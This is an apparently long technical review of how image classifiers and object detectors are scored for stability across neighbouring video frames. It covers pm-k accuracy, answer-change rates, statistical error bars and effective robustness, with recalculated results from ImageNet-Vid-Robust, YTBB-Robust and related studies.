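The answer-change rate also depends on the frame rate. If a model changes its answer six times in ten seconds, its answer changes in 2% of consecutive pairs at 30 frames a second but 4% at 15, provided each answer lasts long enough for the slower sampling to catch it. Counting changes per minute gives 36 at both frame rates. *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry* (2026) uses such a rate for a system that labels tissue layers as a surgical instrument passes through them. It divides the number of label changes by the length of the video in minutes and by 28, the number of sectors the system labels separately, and it includes frames that no clinician has labelled.

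Some changes in such footage are real, because the instrument moves from one layer to the next. The surgical study therefore makes the same calculation on the clinicians' labels as a reference. It also reports the share of changes that go backwards, to a shallower layer. Camera movement causes a similar problem in the drone study, *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, which uses the raw rate only as a diagnostic. Reviewed frame sets largely avoid these problems because people have confirmed that the frames look alike.

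Even there, a change in the predicted label is not always a mistake, since a frame can have several correct labels. Mapping ImageNet's labels to broader ones can lower the rate, because switches between closely related labels no longer count. Like any measure of stability, the rate should be reported alongside accuracy.

### Two models with equally many errors

Shankar and colleagues use a pair of example videos to show how their score differs from that of Gu and colleagues. A slightly larger example, in which ten videos each supply an anchor and 20 neighbours, also illustrates the other scores. Model A misclassifies all 20 neighbours in one video and none in the other nine. Model B misclassifies two neighbours in every video.

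A model that fails on all 20 frames around an anchor almost certainly fails on the anchor too, so we assume that A does. We also assume that B is right on every anchor and that each of its two errors per video falls between correctly classified frames.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours classified correctly | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on anchors | 90% | 100% |
| Conditional accuracy | 100% | 90% |
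| pm-10 accuracy | 90% | 0% |
| Answer changes between consecutive frames | 0% | 20% |

(The last row assumes that A gives the same wrong label throughout its bad video. Each of B's errors causes two changes, one into the wrong answer and one out of it.)

A's conditional accuracy is perfect because A failed only in a video whose anchor it got wrong, and conditional accuracy excludes such videos. If A had classified that anchor correctly, its conditional accuracy would have been 180 / 200 = 90%, the same as B's, and its pm-10 accuracy would still have been 90%.

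Which model is better depends on how it will be used. If a gate opens as soon as any frame gets the label "delivery van", one wrong frame is enough to let the wrong vehicle in. Such a system needs a high pm-k accuracy, so A is the safer choice.

Conditional accuracy suits a phone app that shows a live label and takes a picture when the user presses a button. The user presses the button after seeing the right label, and the phone saves a frame from a moment later. The share of saved frames with the right label is a conditional accuracy. The answer-change rate suits a live caption, because constant switching would annoy people. It is also the only one of the three scores that an operator can keep calculating after installation, when nobody is labelling the footage.

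With recorded video, B can be the better model. Software that labels each video by majority vote would correct B's two errors every time and get all ten videos right, whereas A would still get one wrong. Shankar and colleagues accept that smoothing can reduce flicker in recorded footage, but they argue for a strict score because some systems have to answer immediately. A tester who plans to pool answers should score the pooled answers.

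### How the number of frames changes the score

If a classifier has the same chance p of an error on each frame, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n frames is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This grows quickly:

| Neighbours in the set | 1% error per frame | 3% error per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% |
| 40 | 33% | 70% |

The classifier is the same in every row, so a pm-k accuracy means little unless the tester also reports the number of frames per set.

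A classifier's errors on neighbouring frames are correlated, because whatever confuses it in one frame, such as an odd pose or a branch across the animal's face, is usually still there in the next. Engstrom and colleagues' measurements give an idea of how strong this dependence can be, though they come from altered photographs rather than video. Their ResNet-50 was right on 76.0% of unaltered ImageNet photographs and 63.4% after one random rotation and shift. If errors on different copies of a photograph were independent, the network would have been right on all ten random copies for only about 1% of photographs (0.634¹⁰). It was right on all ten for 47.8%. For 31.4% of photographs, it was right on every one of a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift. Because some photographs fail much more easily than others, extra copies reveal fewer new failures than the table above would predict.

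Dependence between frames weakens the effect of set size but doesn't remove it, so unequal sets can still affect scores. In Shankar and colleagues' 2019 version of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, sets had between 1 and 20 similar frames, with a median of 20. All models were tested on the same sets, so this variation does little harm to a ranking of models within that collection. Comparisons between collections, or between parts of one, are riskier. If strict reviewers remove half the neighbouring frames, a model looks more robust because the hardest frames are gone and because it has fewer chances to fail.

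One remedy is to score every set as if it had the same number of neighbours, m. If a set has n neighbours and the classifier is wrong on w of them, the chance that a random draw of m contains no error is

C(n − w, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m frames from n. Averaging this over all sets gives the expected score without any actual drawing. For model B above, with n = 20, w = 2 and m = 10, the result is 24%, compared with 0% when all 20 neighbours count. Model A stays at 90%. Sets with fewer than m neighbours have to go, so a tester should choose an m that most sets can supply.

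### Why 3% became 16 points

Shankar and colleagues put the loss in Gu and colleagues' study at around 3%, compared with a median drop of 16 points in their own tests on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. They attribute the difference mainly to Gu and colleagues' less strict score. That seems right, but the footage and the training also differed, so the score doesn't explain all of it.

YTBB-Robust allows a closer comparison because its anchors come from Gu and colleagues' collection, the footage on which all their models were trained. After further training on that footage, Shankar and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 91.4% on the anchors and 82.0% on pm-10, a drop of 9.4 points. Matching the footage and training therefore reduces the drop from roughly 16 points to 9.4, and the remaining threefold difference is mostly due to how the two teams scored their models.

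A rough calculation shows that the two results are compatible. An error rate of 3% on each of 20 neighbours means an average of 0.6 errors per set. If these errors were independent, 46% of sets would contain at least one. The 9.4-point drop means that the model failed on at least one neighbour in about 10% of the sets whose anchor it got right. For both figures to hold, failing sets would need to average about six wrong frames (0.6 / 0.10), which is plausible when one pose or obstruction lasts for several frames. Six is only a rough estimate, because the 3% comes from different models and unreviewed frames.

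Shankar and colleagues also point to the lack of human review in the earlier study. This can't explain its smaller losses, since review reduced the drop on both of their collections.

Neither figure is the true size of the problem. The 16 points mean that about one extra set in six contains at least one wrong frame, though a reader who sees only that figure may think that the classifier is wrong on one extra frame in six. The 3% on its own may lead a reader to conclude that modern classifiers have little difficulty with video frames.

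### A fixed set of hard frames

Pm-k accuracy scores each model on its own worst frame in each set. If one model misclassifies only the third neighbour in a set and another misclassifies only the seventeenth, the set counts as wrong for both. Critics could object that this compares the models on different images.

Shankar and colleagues checked this by choosing the neighbouring frame in each set that the most models got wrong and using it for every model. Accuracy still dropped substantially, but by less than when they chose the worst frame for each model separately.

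A model that misclassifies the fixed frame also fails the set under pm-k, but pm-k counts failures on the other neighbours too, so the drop on the fixed frame is smaller. It was still substantial, which shows that many models misclassify the same frames and that the failures can't all be quirks of individual networks.

A fixed set is convenient to share, since a new model needs only one prediction per anchor and the score is ordinary accuracy. But the frames in the set depend on the models used to choose them. Those models will tend to score lower than a new model that makes just as many mistakes overall but on different frames. A fairer design would choose the frames with one group of models and test a different group on them.

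### pm-k for object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object and gives it a label and a confidence score, so its answer for a frame can be partly right. A box counts as correct if it has the same label as an annotated box and overlaps it enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Average precision summarises how well the detector finds objects of one class without adding false boxes. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean over all classes.

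For each anchor, Shankar and colleagues find the neighbour on which the detector's average precision is lowest. They replace the anchor with that frame and calculate mAP over all the substituted frames. Average precision is undefined for a class that isn't in the frame, so they choose the worst frame by averaging only over the classes present.

This search picks the worst frame in each set separately, but mAP depends on a confidence ranking of the detector's boxes from all the frames together. The selected frames may not give the lowest possible mAP, so the result only approximates the worst case. Because objects move, the method also needs annotated boxes in every frame, so Shankar and colleagues tested detectors only on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

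### How much of a difference is chance?

Each frame set either passes or fails, and pm-k accuracy is the proportion that pass. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the score and N is the number of sets. Shankar and colleagues' ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 52.5% on 1,109 sets, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points and a 95% interval of about ±2.9 points. They report an interval of 49.5% to 55.5%, using the Clopper-Pearson method, which calculates it from exact probabilities.

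Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied such intervals for tests of language models, but the arithmetic is the same for any answer scored right or wrong. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the simple formula for large samples. In their simulations with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide and recommend either a Wilson interval, which uses a different approximation, or a Bayesian interval. The choice barely matters with 1,000 sets, but it matters a lot with the four zebra anchors in YTBB-Robust. If a classifier got all four right, the simple formula would give an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval would run from 51% to 100% and the Clopper-Pearson interval from 40% to 100%.

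Scores that count individual pairs need more care. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 21,070 pairs but only 1,109 videos, and frames from one video tend to succeed or fail together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for this situation:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE is the standard error, n is the number of pairs, sᵢ is the result for pair i (1 or 0), and s̄ is the average result. The sum covers every combination of two different pairs from the same video, counted in both orders. When errors cluster within videos, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. For model A's 90% accuracy on neighbours, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points and the corrected one gives 9.5. Model A's errors all fall in one of the ten videos, so the results carry no more information than ten single answers would. Miller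 found that the correction tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. For conditional accuracy, where the number of eligible pairs varies by model, an easier method is to draw whole videos at random with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much the score varies.

When comparing two models on the same sets, a tester should look at the difference set by set. Suppose model X passes 560 of 1,000 sets and model Y passes 530:

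| | Y passes | Y fails |
|---|---|---|
| X passes | 480 | 80 |
| X fails | 50 | 390 |

Treating the two scores as unrelated gives the 3-point difference a margin of 4.4 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. But the models agree on 870 sets, which give no evidence about which model is better. Miller's paired formula is √(Var(s_X − s_Y)/n), where Var is the variance of the difference between the models' results on each set and n is now the number of sets. The resulting margin is 2.2 points, so X is probably better.

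The same reasoning applies to the accuracy drop, because anchor accuracy and pm-k accuracy come from the same sets. For the ResNet-50 above, which dropped by 15.0 points, combining the two separate standard errors suggests a margin of 4.0 points. If the anchor belongs to the set, the margin can instead be calculated from the number of sets in which the model was right on the anchor and wrong on some neighbour, which gives 2.1 points.

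This affects at least one published judgement. A ResNet-50 that Shankar and colleagues trained further on video frames dropped by 15.1 points, and a detector built on the same network and used as a classifier dropped by 12.3. They call the improvement "well within the error bars". But the improvement of 2.8 points is only just inside the margin for a difference between two such drops, which is about 2.9 points if the models' failures are unrelated. The two models probably fail on many of the same sets, so a paired comparison would narrow the margin and might well find a small but real improvement. The printed averages aren't enough to settle this, which is a good reason to publish results for every set.

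Testing many models creates the opposite danger of finding differences that don't exist. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair at the usual 5% level. At least one false difference appeared in 19% of the simulations. In the same paper's comparison of six real language models on 1,497 shared questions, five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ, but only three did after correcting for the number of comparisons. Shankar and colleagues' 47 classifiers form 1,081 pairs, so if all of them were equally good, about 54 pairs would appear to differ by chance. Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether the models differ at all, and only then comparing pairs, with a correction.

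## How ImageNet-trained classifiers and object detectors scored

The first large measurements of classifiers on neighbouring video frames date from 2019 and cover networks designed between 2012 and 2018. These networks' scores are now historical, but they established how much the variation between frames affected ordinary classifiers and whether the effect shrank as classifiers became more accurate.

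### Accuracy and steadiness on YouTube frames

Gu and colleagues tested 12 network designs, from MobileNet-V1, a small network for phones, to the much larger Inception-ResNet-V2. They trained each design on the YouTube anchors twice, once from scratch and once starting from a version already trained on ImageNet, for a total of 24 networks. Developers often vary the colours of training images, but the team only cropped and resized them, since varying the colours could have made some networks steadier than others.

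The networks trained from scratch classified 72.5% to 80.4% of test anchors correctly. Those pretrained on ImageNet scored higher, from 83.9% for MobileNet-V1 to 88.7% for Inception-ResNet-V2. In both groups, conditional accuracy fell steadily as the gap between the frames grew.

The more accurate networks were also steadier, which is more convincing because conditional accuracy tends to make weaker networks look steadier than they are. But every network pretrained on ImageNet was more accurate than every network trained from scratch, so some of the trend across all 24 networks may come from the extra training images and not from better designs. Gu and colleagues concluded optimistically that researchers should keep looking for designs and training methods that raise accuracy, since steadiness would improve too.

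### ImageNet classifiers on reviewed frames

Shankar and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on their two reviewed collections without training them on video. ResNet-50 correctly classified 67.5% of the 1,109 anchors in ImageNet-Vid-Robust (about 749), but its pm-10 accuracy was only 52.5%, meaning that it classified every frame correctly in 582 frame sets. On YTBB-Robust, its accuracy fell from 57.0% on the anchors to 43.8% on the pm-10 measure.

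The appendix to the 2019 preprint lists every model. The selection below runs from AlexNet, the 2012 network that made this kind of classifier popular, to NASNet-Large, which an automated design search produced about five years later. Each cell gives anchor accuracy, pm-10 accuracy and the drop in percentage points, in that order.

| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.4% → 32.0% (17.4) | 45.3% → 30.5% (14.8) |
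| VGG-16 | 61.4% → 43.1% (18.3) | 55.4% → 40.1% (15.3) |
| ResNet-18 | 61.9% → 41.5% (20.4) | 54.4% → 38.1% (16.3) |
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% → 52.5% (15.0) | 57.0% → 43.8% (13.2) |
| ResNet-152 | 72.8% → 57.0% (15.8) | 60.8% → 46.5% (14.3) |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 75.7% → 58.7% (17.0) | 64.5% → 50.4% (14.1) |
| NASNet-Large | 77.6% → 62.1% (15.5) | 64.9% → 51.4% (13.5) |

(Another network, PNASNet-5-Large, had slightly higher anchor accuracy on YTBB-Robust, at 65.2%, but slightly lower pm-10 accuracy, at 51.0%.)

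Between AlexNet and NASNet-Large, accuracy on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors rose by 28 points, while the drop from anchor to pm-10 accuracy shrank by only two. Shankar and colleagues describe the relation between the two accuracies as approximately linear, and the correlation across the 32 networks trained only on ImageNet is 0.98. On the best-fitting line, each extra point of anchor accuracy comes with about 1.07 points of pm-10 accuracy. If the line continued to perfect anchor accuracy, the drop would still be about 15 points. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it supports Shankar and colleagues' view that ordinary gains in accuracy were not going to close the gap.

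The apparent conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that better networks were steadier comes mostly from measuring the drop in points rather than as a share of anchor accuracy. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, AlexNet's pm-10 accuracy is 65% of its anchor accuracy, while NASNet-Large's is 80%. When NASNet-Large recognises an object in the anchor, it is therefore considerably more likely than AlexNet to recognise it throughout the set, which agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding. NASNet-Large loses almost as many points as AlexNet only because its anchor accuracy is much higher.

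### Checking the median drops

The abstract of *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* gives median accuracy drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 points on YTBB-Robust. Recalculating these medians from the preprint's full tables shows that the YTBB-Robust figure is misleading.

| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Median in the abstract | 16 | 10 |
| Median of all listed models | 17.0 (45 models) | 14.9 (60 models) |
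| Median of models trained only on ImageNet | 17.5 (32 models) | 14.9 (43 models) |
| Range for models trained only on ImageNet | 14.1 to 20.4 | 13.2 to 18.6 |

The reported median drop of 16 points is a little low. The reported 10-point drop on YTBB-Robust doesn't describe ImageNet-trained classifiers, since all 43 of them drop by at least 13 points on that dataset. Only two of the 60 models drop by less than 10 points, and both had further training on YouTube frames. Even the eight models with that training have a median drop of 11.6 points.

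The preprint doesn't explain how the team calculated the 10-point figure. It may come from the main results table, where five representative models drop by 13.2, 16.6, 10.4, 9.4 and 8.2 points on YTBB-Robust, a median of 10.4. But the median for the six models shown on ImageNet-Vid-Robust is 14.8 rather than 16, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The body of the paper gives another pair of medians for ImageNet-trained models, 15.0 and 13.2 points, but these are ResNet-50's own drops. ResNet-50 represents the other models poorly, because it has the smallest drop of the 43 networks on YTBB-Robust and the second smallest of the 32 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. ResNet-34, a shallower network of the same type, is half a point more accurate on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors, but its accuracy drops by 20.0 points.

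The correction matters most when comparing the two collections. For networks trained only on ImageNet, the medians differ by 2.6 points, whereas the abstract's figures differ by six and suggest that classifiers are much steadier on YouTube footage. The version of the paper that Shankar and colleagues published in 2021 repeats the figures of 16 and 10 points, although by then they had added more models, including CLIP, which learned from captioned web images.

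The appendix's confidence intervals for YTBB-Robust are too wide, and anyone reusing them should also recalculate them. For ResNet-50's accuracy on the anchor frames, the appendix gives an interval of 54.1% to 60.0%, while the main table gives 54.9% to 59.2%. The wider interval matches a sample of 1,109 frame sets, which is the size of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but YTBB-Robust has 2,030. The accuracies themselves are the same in both places.

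### Which frames and classes cause the errors

Shankar and colleagues counted how often frames at each distance from the anchor caused an error, across all their models. Errors became more frequent with distance, both before and after the anchor, in both collections. Because each distance was counted separately, the scoring method doesn't explain the pattern. The pattern also held after reviewers had removed the dissimilar pairs. Evidently, frames that people accept as similar can still differ by varying amounts, and classifiers fail more often when the differences have had more time to build up.

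To check whether a few difficult classes caused the large average drop, the team broke down the results of their most accurate network, the fine-tuned ResNet-152, by class. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, its overall drop was 14.4 points and the median drop across classes was 14.0. The median would have been near zero if a handful of classes had caused the whole effect. On YTBB-Robust, the overall drop was 8.9 points and the median was 6.7, so the errors there were somewhat more concentrated.

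Lions and monkeys were among the hardest classes on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. But with 1,109 anchors and 30 classes, the average class has 37 anchors, so a 15-point drop in its accuracy has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The evidence that accuracy drops for most classes is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which classes are worst. The per-class results also come from a single network trained on video, so the pattern for ordinary ImageNet classifiers could differ.

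### Object detectors

An example with one class illustrates the inputs to an object detector's mean average precision (mAP). Suppose the test frames contain four squirrels and a detector draws five boxes labelled "squirrel". In order of decreasing confidence, the first, second and fourth boxes are right, and the third and fifth are wrong.

Going down this list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of squirrels found so far. The detector finds the first squirrel at a precision of 1/1, the second at 2/2 and the third at 3/4. It never finds the fourth, which counts as zero. Average precision is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 69%. (Benchmarks differ slightly in how they calculate the average.)

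Average precision would have been 50% if the detector had also missed the third squirrel, had drawn that box too far from the animal, or had labelled it "rabbit". Because a fall in mAP can come from missed objects, misplaced boxes or wrong names, a 14-point drop in mAP is not equivalent to a 14-point drop in accuracy, which measures the share of frames classified correctly.

Shankar and colleagues tested three video-trained detectors on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, scoring each detector on the frame in each set where it did worst. To separate finding an object from naming it, they also calculated a localisation score, which measures only whether the box is in the right place, regardless of the label.

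| Detector | Detection mAP | Localisation mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 62.8 → 48.8 (14.0) | 76.6 → 64.2 (12.4) |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.1 → 50.6 (12.5) | 77.8 → 66.3 (11.5) |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 79.4 → 63.7 (15.7) | 80.9 → 70.3 (10.6) |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because R-FCN had different training data and the team tested it on an older subset of the videos.

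Detection scores fell by 12.5 to 15.7 points, and the abstract's median of 14 is correct here. Localisation scores also fell, by 10.6 to 12.4 points, so the detectors were failing to locate objects as well as mislabelling them. In one example from the paper, a detector labels a fox correctly in the anchor frame but calls it a sheep in a nearby frame. In others, involving an aeroplane and a motorcycle, the box is also in the wrong place.

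When only localisation is scored, the drop shrinks by about a tenth for the two Faster R-CNN detectors and by a third for R-FCN. Shankar and colleagues' statement that switching to localisation "does not improve the drop" is therefore nearly true of the first two. R-FCN's detection score is only 1.5 points below its localisation score on the anchor frames but 6.6 points below it on the worst frames, which suggests that wrong labels matter more for this detector. With three detectors, two of them closely related, it is hard to say which pattern is more typical.

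### Following each object through a video

A frame set covers only the frames around one anchor, but detection researchers have also tried to measure stability by following each object through a whole video. In *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, Zhang and Wang (2016) proposed an early score that combines interruptions in detection with jitter in the position, size and shape of the box. They found little correlation between this score and accuracy.

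Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, used a simpler measure. For two adjacent frames, they count the objects present in both and subtract those that the detector finds in only one:

consistency = (shared objects − found only in the first − found only in the second) / shared objects

In one example, Mask R-CNN processes two pictures of the same four people, taken 0.03 seconds apart. It detects three of the four in each picture, but misses a woman in the first and a man in the second. Its consistency is therefore (4 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 50%, although it detects 75% of the people in each picture.

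Tung and colleagues tested four widely used detectors on videos from the Multiple Object Tracking Challenge, whose annotations identify each object from frame to frame. Average consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video. Even at 97.1% consistency, the average object appears in or disappears from the output almost once a second in video running at 30 frames a second. *Albireo* explains that some systems make this worse by dropping an object after one miss and then waiting for several new detections before showing it again, so a single bad frame removes the object for several frames.

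Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify them, were more accurate and more consistent than the faster single-stage detectors, RetinaNet and SSD. This seems to conflict with the low correlation that Zhang and Wang found, and with a later result for 3D detectors. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compared many 3D detectors on Waymo driving data and found no evident relation between mAP and stability.

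The difference probably lies in the measures. Tung and colleagues' consistency depends only on whether the detector finds an object. A detector that finds 95% of the objects in every frame can be inconsistent on at most 10% of them, so high accuracy on this count guarantees fairly high consistency. Wang and colleagues instead measure how much the detector's output for an object wobbles:

stability = confidence agreement × (position agreement + size agreement + heading agreement) / 3

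Each agreement lies between 0 and 1 and is calculated after removing the object's real movement. Suppose confidence agreement is 0.90 and the other three are 0.94, 0.92 and 0.84. The average of those three is 0.90, so stability is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. CenterPoint, a popular detector, had a stability score of 80.52 out of 100 for vehicles. Slight variation between frames in every quantity can produce a score at that level, even if the detector never loses a vehicle. Most of this variation doesn't affect mAP, because any box with enough overlap counts as correct, so there is little reason to expect stability and mAP to rise together.

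### Measurements from 2026

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) tested recent traffic-sign detectors on night-time driving footage from India. It compared mAP on a published set of selected images with mAP on every frame of the recordings those images came from.

| Model | Selected images | Every frame |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-LLTS | 90.0 | 60.5 |
| YOLO-TS | 90.8 | 70.5 |
| LENS-Net | 94.5 | 65.7 |

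The losses of 20 to 30 points are larger than those of the 2019 detectors, but they measure something different. The image set excludes frames with severe glare or motion blur, whereas the video test includes them, so the losses show how much selecting images raises a detector's score. A detector could lose this much without changing its answer between similar frames. The video scores also seem to come from a single recording of dense traffic, because the score listed there for the team's own system, Edge-TSR, is identical to its score on that recording. Still, the choice of images affected the ranking as well as the scores. LENS-Net had the highest mAP on the selected images but scored below YOLO-TS on the video.

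Mishra and colleagues also measured flicker directly, as how often the label changed between consecutive observations of the same sign. Edge-TSR takes a vote over the last five classifications, then locks the label until strong evidence contradicts it. Its labels changed in 0.69% of cases, compared with 2.23% without the locking. Both figures are for a system that smooths its labels, so the classifier alone may well flicker more. The system also classifies signs only on every third frame and keeps the label for the two in between, which could lower the rate further.

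A version that kept its first confident answer, without voting, changed its label in 1.24% of cases. It was steadier than the version with voting alone but less accurate (62.6% against 65.2%), because it also kept wrong answers. The full system reached 75.3% accuracy.

All these measurements require people to label the objects, which is expensive for long recordings. Rosasco, Volta and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this work by running several detectors on the same video and noting when each detects a relevant object. The periods on which the detectors agree become the reference for scoring each one. This makes it practical to compare detectors on long videos, but a mistake that most of the detectors share becomes part of the reference, and a detector that avoids it scores lower. Their score also includes computing efficiency, so a tester interested only in stability would have to report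 stability separately.

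## Comparing models at equal ordinary accuracy

A single score on video frames mixes a model's steadiness with its general accuracy. Pm-10 accuracy favours models that recognise more objects to begin with, while the accuracy drop tends to favour weak ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two invented models. The first falls from 80% on an ordinary test to 75% on a harder one, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the harder test but loses 14 points, compared with five for the first.

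They solve this by working out how well a typical model with the same ordinary accuracy does on the harder test, then measuring how far above or below that level the model being tested scores.

### Effective and relative robustness

The distance from the typical level is the model's effective robustness:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the harder one. β(acc₁) is the accuracy that standard models with the same acc₁ tend to reach on the harder test. Taori and colleagues define standard models as networks trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000-class training set, without any method aimed at robustness, and they used 78 of them.

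To find β, Taori and colleagues convert every accuracy p into its log-odds, or logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fit a straight line through the standard models. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4. On this scale, going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is a much larger step than going from 50% to 51%. They chose the scale because it gave the best straight-line fits. It also keeps β from exceeding 100%.

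The seven networks tabulated in the previous section are enough to fit a rough version of the line, with accuracy on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors as the ordinary test and pm-10 accuracy as the harder one. The best-fitting line has a slope of almost exactly 1, so a standard network's odds of being correct on pm-10 are about 0.48 times its odds on the anchors.

We can apply the rule to NoisyStudent, a large network trained partly on 300 million extra images labelled by an earlier network. It scored 88.0% on the anchors and 82.1% on pm-10.

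| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Odds on the anchors | 0.880 / 0.120 = 7.33 |
| Predicted odds on pm-10 | 7.33 × 0.48 = 3.5 |
| Predicted pm-10 accuracy | 3.5 / (1 + 3.5) = 78% |
| Effective robustness | 82.1 − 78 = about 4 points |

Taori and colleagues report 2.4 points for the same network, which implies a prediction of 79.7%. They fitted their line to many more networks, including stronger ones, whereas the rough line has to be extrapolated ten points beyond its best network. NoisyStudent is above the line in both calculations, but nearly twice as far above in one as in the other. A published ρ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models were used to fit β.

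A poor model can also have a high ρ. Shankar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to reduce its error on the worst frame near each training frame, and it reached 36.2% accuracy on the anchors and 29.8% on pm-10. The rough line predicts 21% on pm-10, so the model's ρ is more than 8 points, twice NoisyStudent's, even though it fails in seven out of ten frame sets.

To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, which compares a network trained with some method to the same network trained without it:

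τ = acc₂ (with the method) − acc₂ (without it)

An otherwise similar ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on the same video collection reached 65.7% on pm-10, so τ for the worst-frame method is 29.8 − 65.7 = −35.9 points. A useful method should have a positive ρ and a positive τ.

### What 204 models scored

Taori and colleagues calculated these measures for 204 ImageNet models. Besides the standard networks, they included 86 that used some method meant to improve robustness and 30 that had learned from far more images than ImageNet contains. They made two separate comparisons with the video frames:

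| | Ordinary test (acc₁) | Harder test (acc₂) |
|---|---|---|
| From photographs to video frames | ImageNet photographs of the same classes | Anchor frames |
| From one frame to its neighbours | Anchor frames | pm-10 |

Only the second comparison concerns steadiness. Reports that a model is "robust on video" may refer to either.

In the first comparison, accuracy on photographs predicted accuracy on anchors well. The line accounted for 95% of the variation between standard models on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 83% on YTBB-Robust, where the labels match ImageNet's less closely. The main models above the line were some of those trained on much more data. A few ResNet-50s trained on altered images also did better than expected on the YTBB-Robust anchors. For example, training on JPEG-compressed images gave a ρ of 5.4 points and a τ of 6.3, while training on greyscale images gave a ρ of 6.9 and a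 τ of 1.8. These gains did not appear consistently on other natural shifts.

In the second comparison, most of the 86 methods made no difference. A network trained to resist noise or blur usually lost about as much accuracy between the anchor and the worst neighbour as a standard network with the same anchor accuracy. The two exceptions were adversarial training and NoisyStudent.

### Why adversarial training looks both good and bad

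Adversarial training uses images altered, within a small limit, to make the model fail. Networks trained this way had an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But the ResNet-50 variants, which can be compared directly with an ordinary ResNet-50, had an average τ of −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

Both results can hold because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. In Taori and colleagues' tests, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on ImageNet. An adversarially trained version scored 62.4%, and a version trained against alterations twice as large scored 47.9%. Accuracy on the anchors also falls, so β predicts a lower pm-10 accuracy. The adversarially trained network's actual pm-10 accuracy is higher than this prediction, so its ρ is positive, but lower than the ordinary network's, so its τ is negative.

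If the ordinary network lies exactly on the line, the relation between the two measures is simple:

τ = ρ − (fall in the predicted accuracy)

The averages of 6.7 and 4.9 cover all the adversarially trained networks, some of them much larger than ResNet-50. For the ResNet-50 variants alone, the average ρ was 4.3 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 3.9 on YTBB-Robust. To produce the reported τ, the predictions must have fallen by about 12.8 and 4.6 points, since 4.3 − 12.8 = −8.5 and 3.9 − 4.6 = −0.7. (The ordinary ResNet-50 seems to lie a little above the line on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, in which case the first fall was somewhat smaller.)

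One pair of networks from Shankar and colleagues illustrates the trade-off. The adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 (a larger relative of ResNet-50) was the most attack-resistant network available for ImageNet at the time.

| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 67.5% → 52.5% | 57.0% → 43.8% |
| Adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 | 54.3% → 40.8% | 53.6% → 43.2% |

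On YTBB-Robust the two networks are right throughout almost the same share of frame sets, although the adversarially trained one starts 3.4 points lower. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust it starts 13 points lower and makes up little of the difference. Nobody choosing between the two for a product would pick the ResNeXt-101 on these figures. (The paper's table gives its drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust as 12.4 points, but the two accuracies printed there differ by 13.5.)

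The positive ρ still suggests that learning to withstand tiny artificial changes helps a network with the small natural changes between frames. The method would become useful in practice if it reduced ordinary accuracy less.

### NoisyStudent and CLIP

In the second comparison, NoisyStudent was the only model with extra training data that had both high accuracy and a substantial ρ (2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust). The amount of data doesn't explain this, since a ResNeXt-101 trained on a billion Instagram images was only about two points less accurate than NoisyStudent on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors, but its drop was more than twice as large (13.6 points against 5.9). Taori and colleagues suggest that self-training, in which a network learns from another network's labels, may be responsible. That is plausible, but NoisyStudent and the ResNeXt-101 also differ in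 design and training images.

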